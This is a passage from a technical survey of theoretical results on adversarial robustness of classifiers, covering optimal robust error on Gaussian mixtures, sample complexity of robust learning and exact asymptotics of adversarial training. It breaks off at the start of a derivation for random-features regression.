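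Bhagoji and colleagues derived their result using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. If two inputs from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier can give only one answer there, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The more of the two classes the attacker can pair up this way, the higher the minimum error for any classifier.

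Let D be the smallest fraction of each class that must stay in pairs more than 2ε apart, over all ways of matching the two distributions. For balanced classes,

Bayes-optimal robust error = (1 − D)/2.

The pairs show that the robust error can't be lower than (1 − D)/2. Strassen's theorem, which *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) uses for a simpler proof, shows that some classifier reaches this bound. By the theorem, D is the largest possible value of P₊(A) − P₋(A₂ε), where A is any closed set, A₂ε is A enlarged by 2ε, and P₊ and P₋ are probabilities under the two classes. Suppose A attains this maximum and a classifier labels everything within ε of A as +1. The attacker can't push a point of A out of that region, or push in a point that is more than 2ε from A. The robust error is therefore at most [1 − P₊(A) + P₋(A₂ε)]/2 = (1 − D)/2.

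For the Gaussian mixture, Pydi and Jog found the best matching explicitly. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 1, shifting the −1 cloud by 2 towards the +1 cloud reduces the distance between their centres from 6 to 4, and the two densities then overlap by 4.6%. So 4.6% of the −1 class can be paired with +1 inputs exactly 2 away. Half of that is 2.3%, which matches the l2 theorem.

The framework of Bhagoji and colleagues also covers attacks that can't be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels. Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) generalised the lower bound further. The generalised bound is exact for distance-based attacks in spaces where any two points have a midpoint, but it need not be exact otherwise. Dohmatob contrasts this approach with proofs that derive vulnerability from a classifier's ordinary test errors. The transport bound can be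 positive even when a classifier with no standard error exists, because two classes can be perfectly separable and still lie within 2ε of each other. It also applies at every budget, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues note that the concentration bounds are uninformative until the budget passes a threshold. Researchers can compute the transport bound from samples alone, so they can apply it to photographs.

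The lowest robust error depends on ‖μ‖₂ as well as on how concentrated each class is. With σ = 1 and a perturbation budget of 1, it is about 10⁻¹⁹ when ‖μ‖₂ = 10 and 2.3% when ‖μ‖₂ = 3, even though the classes are equally concentrated in both cases.

Pydi and Jog's method also covers Gaussians with different variances, where the best classifier is no longer linear. Suppose two one-dimensional classes are both centred at 0, with standard deviations 1 and 2. Without an attacker, the best rule assigns inputs within 1.36 of zero to the narrow class and everything else to the wide one, with an error of 33.9%. With an attack budget of 0.5, the best boundary moves to 2.35 and the lowest error rises to 45.5%. So when the classes differ in spread, flexible models can have an advantage over linear ones, and the most robust boundary depends on the budget.

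### Unequal class sizes and a third class

For l2 attacks and equal noise in every direction, standard and robust accuracy conflict only when the classes are unequal in size. Dobriban and colleagues use an example in which class +1 has probability 0.2, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The ordinary Bayes classifier predicts +1 when μ·x exceeds 0.69. The robust classifier uses a mean half as large, so its threshold doubles to 1.39.

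| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes (threshold 0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Optimal robust (threshold 1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict −1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under attack, the ordinary Bayes classifier does worse than one that ignores the input. The attacker weakens the evidence in x but doesn't change the class shares, so the best robust classifier gives more weight to the shares. Here, odds of 4 to 1 against class +1 have the same effect as odds of 16 to 1 would without an attacker. As a result, even when there is no attack, the robust classifier misses 65% of inputs from +1, the smaller class, compared with 38% for the ordinary one.

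More data or a bigger model would not remove this conflict. The proof of the l2 theorem shows that for every classifier, some linear classifier with weights along μ is at least as good on both kinds of error. The thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 therefore give all the best trade-offs between the two errors.

With three classes, the best robust classifier can change abruptly as the class shares vary. In the earlier example with centres at −1, 0 and 1, an interval for the middle answer is useless under attack unless it is wider than 2ε, so the best classifier has either a wide interval or none. If the outer classes have equal shares and ε = 0.4, the switch comes at a middle share of about 42%, according to the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues. Just below that share, the best robust classifier never gives the middle answer, and just above it, the classifier gives that answer for everything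 between −2.34 and 2.34. Without an attacker, the interval opens at a share of 23% and widens smoothly as the share grows.

These three-class formulas give the best classifier among those that divide the line (or, in more dimensions, the direction of the means) into at most three consecutive regions. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other classifier does better, but they proved this only when the middle class is rare enough (a share below about 29% in this example). The two-class proof does not carry over, because they found a classifier whose robust errors no single three-region rule can match on all three classes. But that classifier's overall robust error is higher than that of the best three-region rule, so it does not refute the conjecture.

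### How the optimum changes with dimension

For balanced classes, the optimal robust error depends only on the signal μ, the noise σ and the attacker's budget and norm. It does not depend on the sample size n or the parameter count N. The input dimension d matters only through μ. Adding coordinates cannot raise this error if the existing coordinates and the budget stay the same, because a classifier can ignore the new ones.

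Adding informative coordinates lowers the lowest robust error. Suppose every coordinate has a mean of 0.03 and σ = 1. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 coordinates doubles ‖μ‖₂ from 3 to 6. Under an l2 budget of 1, the lowest robust error falls from 2.3% to about 3 in 10 million. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.01, it falls from 2.3% to 0.003%, even though the attacker can change four times as many coordinates. A new coordinate helps against an l-infinity attacker only if its mean is larger than the budget, so with a budget of 0.03, the lowest robust error stays at 50% no matter how many of these coordinates we add.

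If the total signal instead stays fixed and spreads over more coordinates, the lowest robust error under a fixed l-infinity budget rises with d. Let ‖μ‖₂ = 3 at every d, with all coordinates equal, and keep the budget at 0.01. The lowest robust error is then Φ(−(3 − 0.01√d)), which is 2.3% at d = 10,000, 15.9% at d = 40,000 and 50% at d = 90,000. Under an l2 budget of 1, it would be 2.3% at all three sizes. A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate, so in this example its l-infinity robust error would rise steeply with its number of weights, even if its designer knew μ exactly and nothing had gone wrong in training.

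## Robust error when the class means are learned from few samples

The optimal classifiers of the previous section use the true mean μ. In practice, μ has to come from n labelled examples. The simplest method multiplies each input by its label, which turns inputs from class −1 into draws from the +1 cloud, and then takes the average:

ŵ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n.

The classifier predicts the sign of ŵ·x. Here we can trace the excess robust error to sampling noise.

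### The averaging classifier under l2 attacks

Each yᵢxᵢ is μ plus noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Averaging n of them reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the remaining noise is about σ²d/n. In high dimensions this noise is almost perpendicular to μ, so by Pythagoras

alignment ≈ ‖μ‖₂ / √(‖μ‖₂² + σ²d/n).

Suppose ‖μ‖₂ = 3, σ = 1, d = 1,000 and the l2 budget is 1. With 1,000 examples, the noise in the weight vector has squared length 1, the signal has squared length 9, and the alignment is 0.95. The robust error is then 3.2%, while the lowest any classifier can achieve is 2.3%. With 100 examples, the squared length of the noise rises to 10, exceeding that of the signal. The alignment falls to 0.69 and the robust error rises to 14%, although the standard error is still only 1.9%.

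The attack moves the boundary by ε/σ = 1 noise standard deviation at every sample size, as in the isoperimetric formula. Sample size affects the robust error only through the standard error, meaning the error before the attack.

The alignment depends on dimension d and sample size n only through the ratio d/n. If we keep 1,000 examples and add 9,000 coordinates of pure noise, d/n rises from 1 to 10 and the robust error again rises from 3.2% to 14%. The noise leaves the Bayes-optimal error unchanged. It also gives the classifier ten times as many weights, but cutting the sample to a tenth raises the robust error by the same amount without adding any weights.

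### The averaging classifier under l-infinity attacks

An l-infinity attacker can lower the score by ε‖ŵ‖₁, so every non-zero weight helps the attack, even if its coordinate carries no information about the class. Let μ have a single non-zero coordinate of 3, with d = 1,000, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The other 999 weights should be zero, but sampling noise gives them an average size of 0.025. They add about 25 to ‖ŵ‖₁, while the useful weight adds 3. The robust error is 2.5%, about thirteen times the Bayes-optimal 0.19%.

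Soft-thresholding the average by ε is a small change to the method that removes nearly all of this excess. It leaves only one or two of the 999 noise weights nonzero. The table gives approximate errors for this sparse mean at several sample sizes.

| Examples | Standard error, plain average | l2 robust error (ε = 1), plain average | l-infinity robust error (ε = 0.1), plain average | l-infinity robust error (ε = 0.1), soft-thresholded average |
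|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 14% | 43% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 2.4% | 0.44% | 0.19% |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Concentration of measure explains very little of the 43% robust error. For a classifier with a standard error of 1.9%, the isoperimetric inequality implies only that the l-infinity robust error is at least 2.5% at this budget. The rest comes from small incorrect weights spread over a thousand coordinates. The shortage of data is not the whole cause, because thresholding reduces the error to 1.6% with the same 100 examples.

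### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the gap between the data needed for accuracy and for l-infinity robustness can grow with the dimension d. In their Gaussian model, μ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the noise level σ is at most c·d^(1/4) for a constant c.

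With this much noise, a single example is enough for a standard error below 1%, provided that c is small enough. The alignment of one example with μ is only about 1/(c·d^(1/4)), but the ratio ‖μ‖₂/σ grows as d^(1/4)/c. The factors of d^(1/4) cancel, so the standard error is about Φ(−1/c²) when d is large. For c = 0.5, this is 0.003%.

The same cancellation does not happen under an l-infinity attack. The average margin before the attack is ŵ·μ, which is about d, and the attack lowers the margin by up to ε‖ŵ‖₁. While noise dominates the weights, ‖ŵ‖₁ is about 0.8·dσ/√n, where 0.8 is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. The attack therefore causes errors on at least about half the inputs until n exceeds roughly 0.64·ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed is of order ε²√d.

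For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, one example gives a standard error of 0.004% and a robust error of about 53%. Two examples reduce the robust error to about 7%, and four reduce it to 0.03%. Robust accuracy therefore needs only a few more examples than standard accuracy in this setting. The gap is larger for d = 100 million and σ = 50, where one example gives excellent standard accuracy but the averaging classifier needs more than 100 examples to get its robust error below 50%.

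Schmidt and colleagues show that, for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.

Their lower bound covers every learning method, including those that produce non-linear classifiers. It applies when σ = c·d^(1/4) and the coordinates of μ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If n is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost 50% when d is large.

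1. Given the training examples, the remaining uncertainty about μ is Gaussian, centred at a shrunken version m of the average. From the learner's point of view, a fresh input from class +1 therefore follows a Gaussian centred at m, and one from class −1 follows a Gaussian centred at −m with the same spread.
2. The coordinates of m have a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)). The largest of them is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.
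3. If even the largest coordinate is below ε, the attacker can subtract m from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. The two distributions then coincide, and no classifier can do better than 50% on average.

This attack depends on the training data, not the classifier, so the same two perturbations work against every learning method. Schmidt and colleagues compare this with how adversarial examples made for one neural network often cause errors in another. The Bayes-optimal robust error in their model is practically zero at these budgets, so almost all of the 50% is excess error.

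The third step counts only cases where the attacker makes the classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues also counted cases where the classes remain different but are hard to tell apart, which removes the logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds. Once we have the examples, the problem is again a two-class Gaussian mixture, with m in place of μ, so the best learner soft-thresholds m. With one example, d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues is practically zero, but the best possible learner has an error of about 14%, and using the plain average gives 53%.

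The theorem assumes that the learner has no prior reason to favour one direction of μ over another. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images might have less noise, or that a method might have useful knowledge built into it. Such knowledge can matter a great deal, as in the sparse example above, where thresholding works so well because most coordinates of μ are zero.

The gap also depends on the noise being continuous. In a second model, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But a non-linear classifier can first round each coordinate of the attacked input back to +1 or −1, which undoes every l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1. With this step, one example is enough for robustness too.

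Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same patterns in image networks. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, against about 87% without it. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy on this dataset in 2018. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%. When they trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. A fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the two models would suggest.

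These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they do not test the √d law, because the researchers varied the number of images but not the dimension.

### How fast the excess can shrink

Schmidt and colleagues ask how many examples a learner needs to do better than chance under attack. Dan and colleagues ask how quickly the excess robust error falls as the sample grows. Their answer depends on the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

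r = 2‖μ − z‖₂/σ,

where z is again the attacker's best fixed shift. This is the distance between the two class centres after that shift, measured in noise standard deviations. The Bayes-optimal robust error is Φ(−r/2).

Among all problems with the same r, consider the one on which a given method has its largest excess. Dan and colleagues proved that the best achievable value of this worst-case excess is of order

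exp( −(1/8 + o(1))·r² ) · d/n,

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as r grows. (The abstract by Dan and colleagues on the proceedings page has 1/2 in place of 1/8, which would give the same rate if r were defined without the factor 2.)

The averaging classifier shows where both factors come from in the l2 case. When d/n is small, noise in the weights reduces the distance from the cloud's centre to the boundary by about σd/(2n‖μ‖₂) noise standard deviations. This raises the error by that amount times the normal density at r/2, which is proportional to exp(−r²/8). In the l2 example, where r is 4, the excess error is about 0.9 percentage points times d/n. With 10,000 examples this gives 0.09 points, which matches the exact formula. With 100 examples it gives 9 points, but the true excess is 12, so the approximation is already rough at ten weights per example.

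The lower bound uses the same fixed shift, which turns the problem into ordinary classification with mean μ − z. Robust learning is therefore at least as hard as standard learning with that smaller separation, and Dan and colleagues show that it need not be much harder. The smaller separation itself increases the excess. In the l2 example, the attack reduces r from 6 to 4, which makes the excess about 12 times as large for the same sample.

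Dan and colleagues reach the optimal rate by estimating the mean and covariance, computing the attacker's best shift for those estimates, and building the optimal robust classifier as if the estimates were exact. For l-infinity attacks, if the noise is known to be independent with equal variance in every coordinate, this amounts to soft-thresholding the estimated mean.

Plain averaging can fail to reach the optimal robust error even with unlimited data, because its weights converge to μ, which need not be the most robust direction. Dan and colleagues simulated a 50-dimensional problem with an l-infinity budget of 0.1. In one version, the first coordinate of μ is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1. The attacker can cancel the difference between the class means in those 49 coordinates, so the optimal classifier ignores them and has a robust error of 15.9%. The averaging classifier still uses them,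 and its robust error tends to 19.9%. In the simulations, its excess error over the optimum levelled off above zero, while the other method's kept falling.

### When more data hurts

Under l2 attacks, more examples improve the alignment of the averaging classifier and so lower its robust error. Two papers report that more data can worsen the standard performance of adversarially trained models, but this is a different quantity from robust error.

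Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared adversarial training with ordinary training on the Gaussian mixture under l-infinity attacks. They used a linear loss, the negative of the margin y(w·x), and limited the size of each weight. If the budget ε is smaller than every non-zero coordinate of μ, the gap in standard loss between the two models first widens with n and then closes. If ε is larger than every coordinate, the gap keeps widening with n and approaches a finite limit.

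Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, tracked the standard loss of the adversarially trained model by itself. They found that more data always reduces this loss under a weak attack but eventually increases it under a strong one. In between, when ε is slightly below the coordinates of μ, they found a double descent, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again.

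Both proofs rely on a lemma that is wrong for coordinates whose sample average is smaller than ε. According to the lemma, adversarial training gives such a coordinate a weight of the maximum size and the wrong sign, but the correct weight is zero, which has a lower training loss. With this correction, the gap found by Chen and colleagues is half as large but has the same shape. The double descent, which Min and colleagues still reported in the published version of 2021, disappears because the loss now falls steadily with n whenever ε is below every coordinate of μ. The result for strong attacks still holds.

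A one-dimensional example with μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 0.5 and weights between −1 and 1 shows why the gap can widen at first as training examples are added. The corrected gap is 0.01 with one example, peaks at about 0.12 with 14 and falls below 0.01 with 100. Ordinary training needs only a few examples to get the weight's sign right. Adversarial training sets the weight to zero whenever the average is within 0.5 of zero, which is still fairly common with 14 examples and very rare with 100.

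Under a strong attack, the average eventually settles below ε, and adversarial training permanently sets the weight to zero. The model loses all its standard accuracy, but no classifier can have a robust error below 50% in this case, because the attacker can erase every informative coordinate.

Min and colleagues also found that extra data can do harm when performance is measured by classification error instead of the linear loss. In one artificial model, pairs of points from opposite classes lie at heights μ and −μ on either side of a line, and the classifier is a step function that starts out flat and correct. When ε exceeds 2μ, protecting a training point from attack means moving the boundary past its partner, so each new position in the training set tends to add an error. In simulations of a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture with μ = σ = 1, the standard error rose with n when ε was above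 1. When ε was between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell, so an intermediate regime may exist for error rates even though the proof for the linear loss does not cover them.

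## Exact robust error of trained linear classifiers when samples and dimension grow together

The averaging classifier has an explicit formula, but most trained classifiers do not. Training minimises a loss over the examples, and only a numerical search can find the minimiser. Theorists can still calculate the trained classifier's robust error exactly under proportional asymptotics, the limit where the sample size n and the input dimension d both grow while n/d stays fixed. If d stayed fixed while n grew, the sampling noise in the weights would vanish. With n/d fixed, the noise stays comparable with the signal, but in the limit the error no longer varies from one training set to the next.

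### From a training problem to a few numbers

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi carried out this calculation for adversarial training on the Gaussian mixture. Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbation of each training example instead of the example itself. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖w‖∗, so training minimises the average of

ℓ( y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ ),

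where ℓ is a decreasing convex loss, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)).

They assume that ‖μ‖₂ approaches a fixed value as d grows and that the budget stays a fixed fraction of the size of μ. In their l-infinity simulations, they instead use a budget proportional to 1/√d. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, explain that this scale is natural because a weight vector of length 1 that uses all its coordinates has an l1 norm of order √d, so a budget of order 1/√d lowers the margin by an amount comparable with the margin itself. Under these scalings, the Bayes-optimal robust error tends to a constant, so any change in robust error with n/d is a change in the excess over that constant.

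The main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality that Gordon proved in the 1980s. It works in three steps.

1. **Isolate the noise.** Give each training example its own margin variable, and add a multiplier that penalises any mismatch between this variable and the real margin. Training becomes a minimisation over weights and margins combined with a maximisation over the n multipliers u. The n × d matrix Z of noise values now appears only in the term u·Zw.
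2. **Replace the matrix with two vectors.** Let w⊥ be the part of the weight vector perpendicular to μ. The theorem lets us swap u·Zw⊥ for ‖w⊥‖₂(g·u) + ‖u‖₂(h·w⊥), where g has n independent standard normal entries and h has d. Because the problem is convex in the variables being minimised and concave in the others, the two versions have the same limiting solution in the respects that matter here.
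3. **Reduce to scalars.** The new problem depends on the vectors only through a few lengths and averages, so a search over d weights becomes a search over six or seven numbers.

Three of these numbers determine the robust error of a linear classifier: the component of w along μ, the length of w⊥ and the dual norm ‖w‖∗. For l2 attacks, the first two determine the third, and μ matters only through its length. For other norms, rotating the problem changes it, so the distribution of the coordinates of μ matters too.

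### The robust separability threshold

A training set is robustly separable if some w satisfies y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ > 0 for every example, meaning that w classifies them all correctly even under attack. Scaling up such a w drives the training loss to zero. Gradient descent then converges in direction to a maximum-margin classifier, the w with the smallest l2 norm for which every attacked margin is at least 1. If the training set is not robustly separable, the loss has a finite minimiser.

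Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that the change from one case to the other is abrupt. Below a threshold value of n/d, the training set is robustly separable with probability tending to 1, and above the threshold, with probability tending to 0. For l2 attacks and σ = 1, their result can be rearranged as follows. The largest budget that the training set can withstand is the largest κ for which some alignment a satisfies

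n · E[ (κ − a‖μ‖₂ + g)₊² ] ≤ d · (1 − a²),

where g is a standard normal variable and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

A weight vector of length 1 with alignment a gives a typical example a margin of a‖μ‖₂ plus noise. The expectation on the left side is the mean squared shortfall of this margin from the target κ. The right side measures how much of that shortfall the classifier can remove by using the directions perpendicular to μ to fit the noise in the training examples. Extra dimensions help by adding more of these directions, but extra examples add more shortfalls to remove.

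When ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the threshold is about 316 examples per weight with no attack, 14 with an attack budget of 1, 1.5 with a budget of 2 and 0.3 with a budget of 3. When μ is zero, the labels are pure noise and the threshold without an attack is 2. A linear classifier can therefore interpolate its training set with far fewer weights than examples, but a strong enough attacker can prevent interpolation even when the classifier has more weights than examples.

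### l2 attacks: only the alignment changes

The weights affect the l2 robust error only through the alignment a, so n/d can affect it only by changing a. In the separable case, a is the alignment that gives the largest κ in the inequality above. The table shows results for ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and a budget of 1, where the Bayes-optimal robust error is 2.3%.

| Examples per weight (n/d) | Alignment | Standard error | l2 robust error |
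|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.65% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.42% | 5.1% |

On the same samples, the averaging classifier has robust errors of 14%, 3.2% and 2.4%. Most of the excess therefore comes from the shortage of data when there are ten weights per example, but nearly all of it comes from using the maximum-margin solution when there are ten examples per weight. That solution depends heavily on the few examples closest to the boundary.

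Adversarial training with an l2 attack leaves these standard and robust errors unchanged as long as the training set is robustly separable. The attack lowers every margin of a unit-length weight vector by the same ε, so the same vector maximises the smallest margin with or without the attack.

Above the threshold, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that standard accuracy rises with the training budget at every n/d they tried. This happens because stronger l2 adversarial training moves the classifier from the maximum-margin solution towards the averaging classifier, which is better aligned. As the budget approaches the length of the averaging classifier's weight vector, ŵ, the trained weights shrink towards zero. A smooth loss is nearly linear for small weights, and the direction of ŵ minimises it.

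For example, let ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and n/d = 2. The standard error stays at 28% until the training budget reaches about 0.33, where the training set stops being robustly separable. The error then falls towards 21% as the budget approaches 1.22. Above 1.22, the trained weights are exactly zero and the classifier makes no prediction.

To check the theory, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi ran gradient descent with d = 400 and ‖μ‖₂ close to 1, averaging each point over 100 trials. The results matched the predicted curves almost perfectly. Standard accuracy fell steadily as d/n rose, at different rates on the two sides of the threshold. For l2 attacks, robust accuracy must fall too, because both accuracies depend only on the alignment.

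They saw no double descent, in which test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and falls again as the model grows. Taheri and colleagues also found none with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), although adversarially trained linear regression does show it. In their l-infinity experiments, both kinds of error fell as n/d grew, with a second sharp drop just after the threshold. They also proved that under l2 attacks the robust error converges to the Bayes-optimal value as n/d goes to infinity, for any training budget up to ‖μ‖₂.

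### l-infinity attacks: the shape of the weights also counts

With an l-infinity budget of ε₀/√d and σ = 1, the robust error tends to

Φ( −(a‖μ‖₂ − ε₀s) ), where s = ‖w‖₁/(√d‖w‖₂).

The spread s is 1 when all the weights have the same size and close to zero when only a few are large. Two classifiers with the same alignment can therefore differ in robust error. Training can reduce the attacker's effect by concentrating the weights on fewer coordinates, but this also reduces alignment if μ is dense.

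Because of this trade-off, adversarial training affects standard accuracy quite differently than in the l2 case. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that l-infinity adversarial training lowers standard accuracy when the training set is robustly separable. When the set is not robustly separable, standard accuracy first rises with the training budget and then falls, and the turning point depends on n/d. Accuracy eventually falls because, near the budget at which all the weights become zero, the last nonzero weight belongs to the coordinate with the largest sample average, and one coordinate out of 400 carries little information about the class.

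Taheri and colleagues found that the best training budget against l-infinity attacks is typically larger than the attacker's budget, and that it grows as examples become scarcer. Against l2 attacks on the mixture, they found that increasing the training budget always improved robust accuracy, as the shift towards the averaging classifier would suggest. In comparisons by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, averaging does better than adversarial training under l2 attacks, though usually only slightly, while adversarial training does better under l-infinity attacks once the budget is large enough.

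### Unequal features and the choice of penalty

When the noise is equal in every direction, the same classifier direction minimises both standard and l2 robust error, so adversarial training has no advantage when data is plentiful. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, proved a version of this for inputs from a single Gaussian with labels from a noisy linear rule. When all features are of one type, the effect of adversarial training on either error shrinks at least as fast as d/n.

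When there are two types of feature that differ in robustness, adversarial training still has an effect however many examples there are. Protecting the less robust features more strongly during training reduces the number of correctly classified inputs that an attack can flip, but raises the standard error. The robust error still falls overall if the attack budget is small enough. If the attacker mainly changes features that are irrelevant to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes the attack's effect entirely, without a trade-off. If the attacker changes features that determine the label, there is a trade-off, and one intermediate training strength is best.

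Training often also penalises the size of the weights, and the choice of norm for this penalty matters most when data are scarce. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) compared l1, l2 and l3 penalties under l-infinity attacks, again with labels from a linear rule and with each penalty's strength tuned for the best result. At low n/d and large attack budgets, the l1 penalty gave the lowest robust error. The l1 norm is dual to the l-infinity norm, so this penalty limits the quantity that the attacker exploits. As n/d approached zero, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack could flip also approached zero under the l1 penalty, but not under the other two.

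When the penalty was the sum of |wᵢ|^r and n equalled d, the best exponent r moved smoothly from 2 with no attack towards 1 as the attack budget grew. At a moderate budget, an exponent between 1 and 2 beat both 1 and 2. So the penalty alone can change how vulnerable the trained classifier is, even with the same data and number of weights.

### Training one example at a time

The results so far describe the classifier at the end of training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the whole course of l2 adversarial training on two-class Gaussian mixtures, where the classes may have different covariances. Training uses streaming stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a new example. As d grows, the adversarial loss follows a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations. Time in these equations is the number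 of examples seen divided by d, so the curve also shows how the loss depends on n/d for single-pass training.

Some of the sharper results concern a simpler problem, least-squares regression on a single Gaussian class. Here, adversarial training behaves like ordinary training with a learning rate and an l2 penalty that both adapt during training. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best solution, but no constant rate guarantees this for adversarial training. This may be one reason adversarial training is more sensitive to its settings in practice, though the result does not cover classification.

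### Data that are not Gaussian

The formulas use the Gaussian assumption mainly to ensure that the score w·x is normally distributed within each class. A sum of many small independent terms is nearly normal whatever the distribution of the terms, so we would expect the formulas to hold for other data distributions too. Theorems that confirm this are called universality results.

Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, proved that training on a general mixture gives the same limiting errors as training on a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. The main condition is that w·x is close to normal within each class for every weight vector that training might select. They illustrated the result with artificial images from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, after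 passing the images through a random non-linear map. The errors of logistic and ridge regression matched those for a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each type of clothing. This mixture is much more complex than two spherical Gaussians, so even here the simple formulas above would not apply directly.

The theorem also covers only losses that depend on the weights through the scores, plus a separate penalty, so it does not cover adversarial training, where the term ε‖w‖∗ is inside the loss. Taheri and colleagues conjecture that universality extends to adversarial training when the noise has light tails. They support this with a simulation in which the noise in each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the results closely match the Gaussian formulas. But the match may be weaker when l-infinity training concentrates the weights on a few coordinates, because a sum of a few terms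 need not be close to normal.

Other work has found where universality fails. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) gives exact results for a broader family of mixtures and conditions under which only the class means and covariances matter. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) studies mixtures labelled by a random linear rule. Their separability threshold is the same as for a single Gaussian if all the clouds have the same covariance, but the test error can differ when the covariances are very unequal. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect standard accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even though the attack leaves almost all the training data mislabelled. This does not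 happen on the photographs in CIFAR-10.

Universality also does not determine the Bayes-optimal robust error. In the simulation with noise of ±1, a non-linear classifier can remove the noise by rounding, much as in the second model of Schmidt and colleagues. If it then uses the soft-thresholded mean as its weights, it makes no errors, even under small l-infinity attacks, provided at least one coordinate of μ exceeds the attack budget. The best linear classifier has the same robust error as in the Gaussian case, but here all of it is excess error because the Bayes-optimal robust error is zero.

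### Dimension, samples and signal

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use d/n as their measure of overparameterisation, but their curves show vulnerability from limited samples and are not evidence that overparameterisation causes it. As with the averaging classifier, only the ratio matters. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and an l2 budget of 1, either quadrupling the dimension or cutting the sample to a quarter raises the robust error of the maximum-margin classifier from 6.9% at n = d to about 10%. The Bayes-optimal error stays at 2.3%, and enough examples would remove the excess at any dimension.

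The harm from extra dimensions also depends on the assumption that ‖μ‖₂ stays fixed as d grows, so the new coordinates add no signal overall. Suppose instead that d grows from 1,000 to 4,000 and the new coordinates are as informative as the old, so that ‖μ‖₂ doubles from 3 to 6. With 1,000 training examples in both cases, the robust error falls from 6.9% to about 7 in a million, even though the classifier now has four weights per example instead of one.

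In both examples, the number of weights N rose only because the input dimension d did, so neither isolates the effect of extra weights.

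## Models in which parameter count varies separately from input dimension

Hassani and Javanmard train weights on features, as do Vilucchio and colleagues, so both groups can add weights without increasing the input dimension. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, use linear models, as do Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi.

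| Paper | Measure of overparameterisation | What changes when weights are added |
|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | d/n | Weights and attackable coordinates together |
| Donhauser and colleagues | d/n | Weights and attackable coordinates together |
| Hassani and Javanmard | N/n | Weights only |
| Vilucchio and colleagues | N/d, where d counts the hidden variables behind the labels | Weights and the noise in the features |

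### Random-features regression

Hassani and Javanmard study regression rather than classification. The inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, and the target is y = β·x plus label noise, with ‖β‖₂ = 1. The network computes N features of the form max(wⱼ·x, 0) − 1/√(2π), where the wⱼ are fixed random unit vectors, and outputs their sum weighted by the trained weights θⱼ. The attacker moves x by up to ε in l2 norm, and the robust risk is the average squared error after the worst such move. Adversarial training minimises this average over n training examples, with no penalty on the size of the weights.

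Their formula for the robust risk is exact when N, n and d grow in proportion. The derivation has three main steps.

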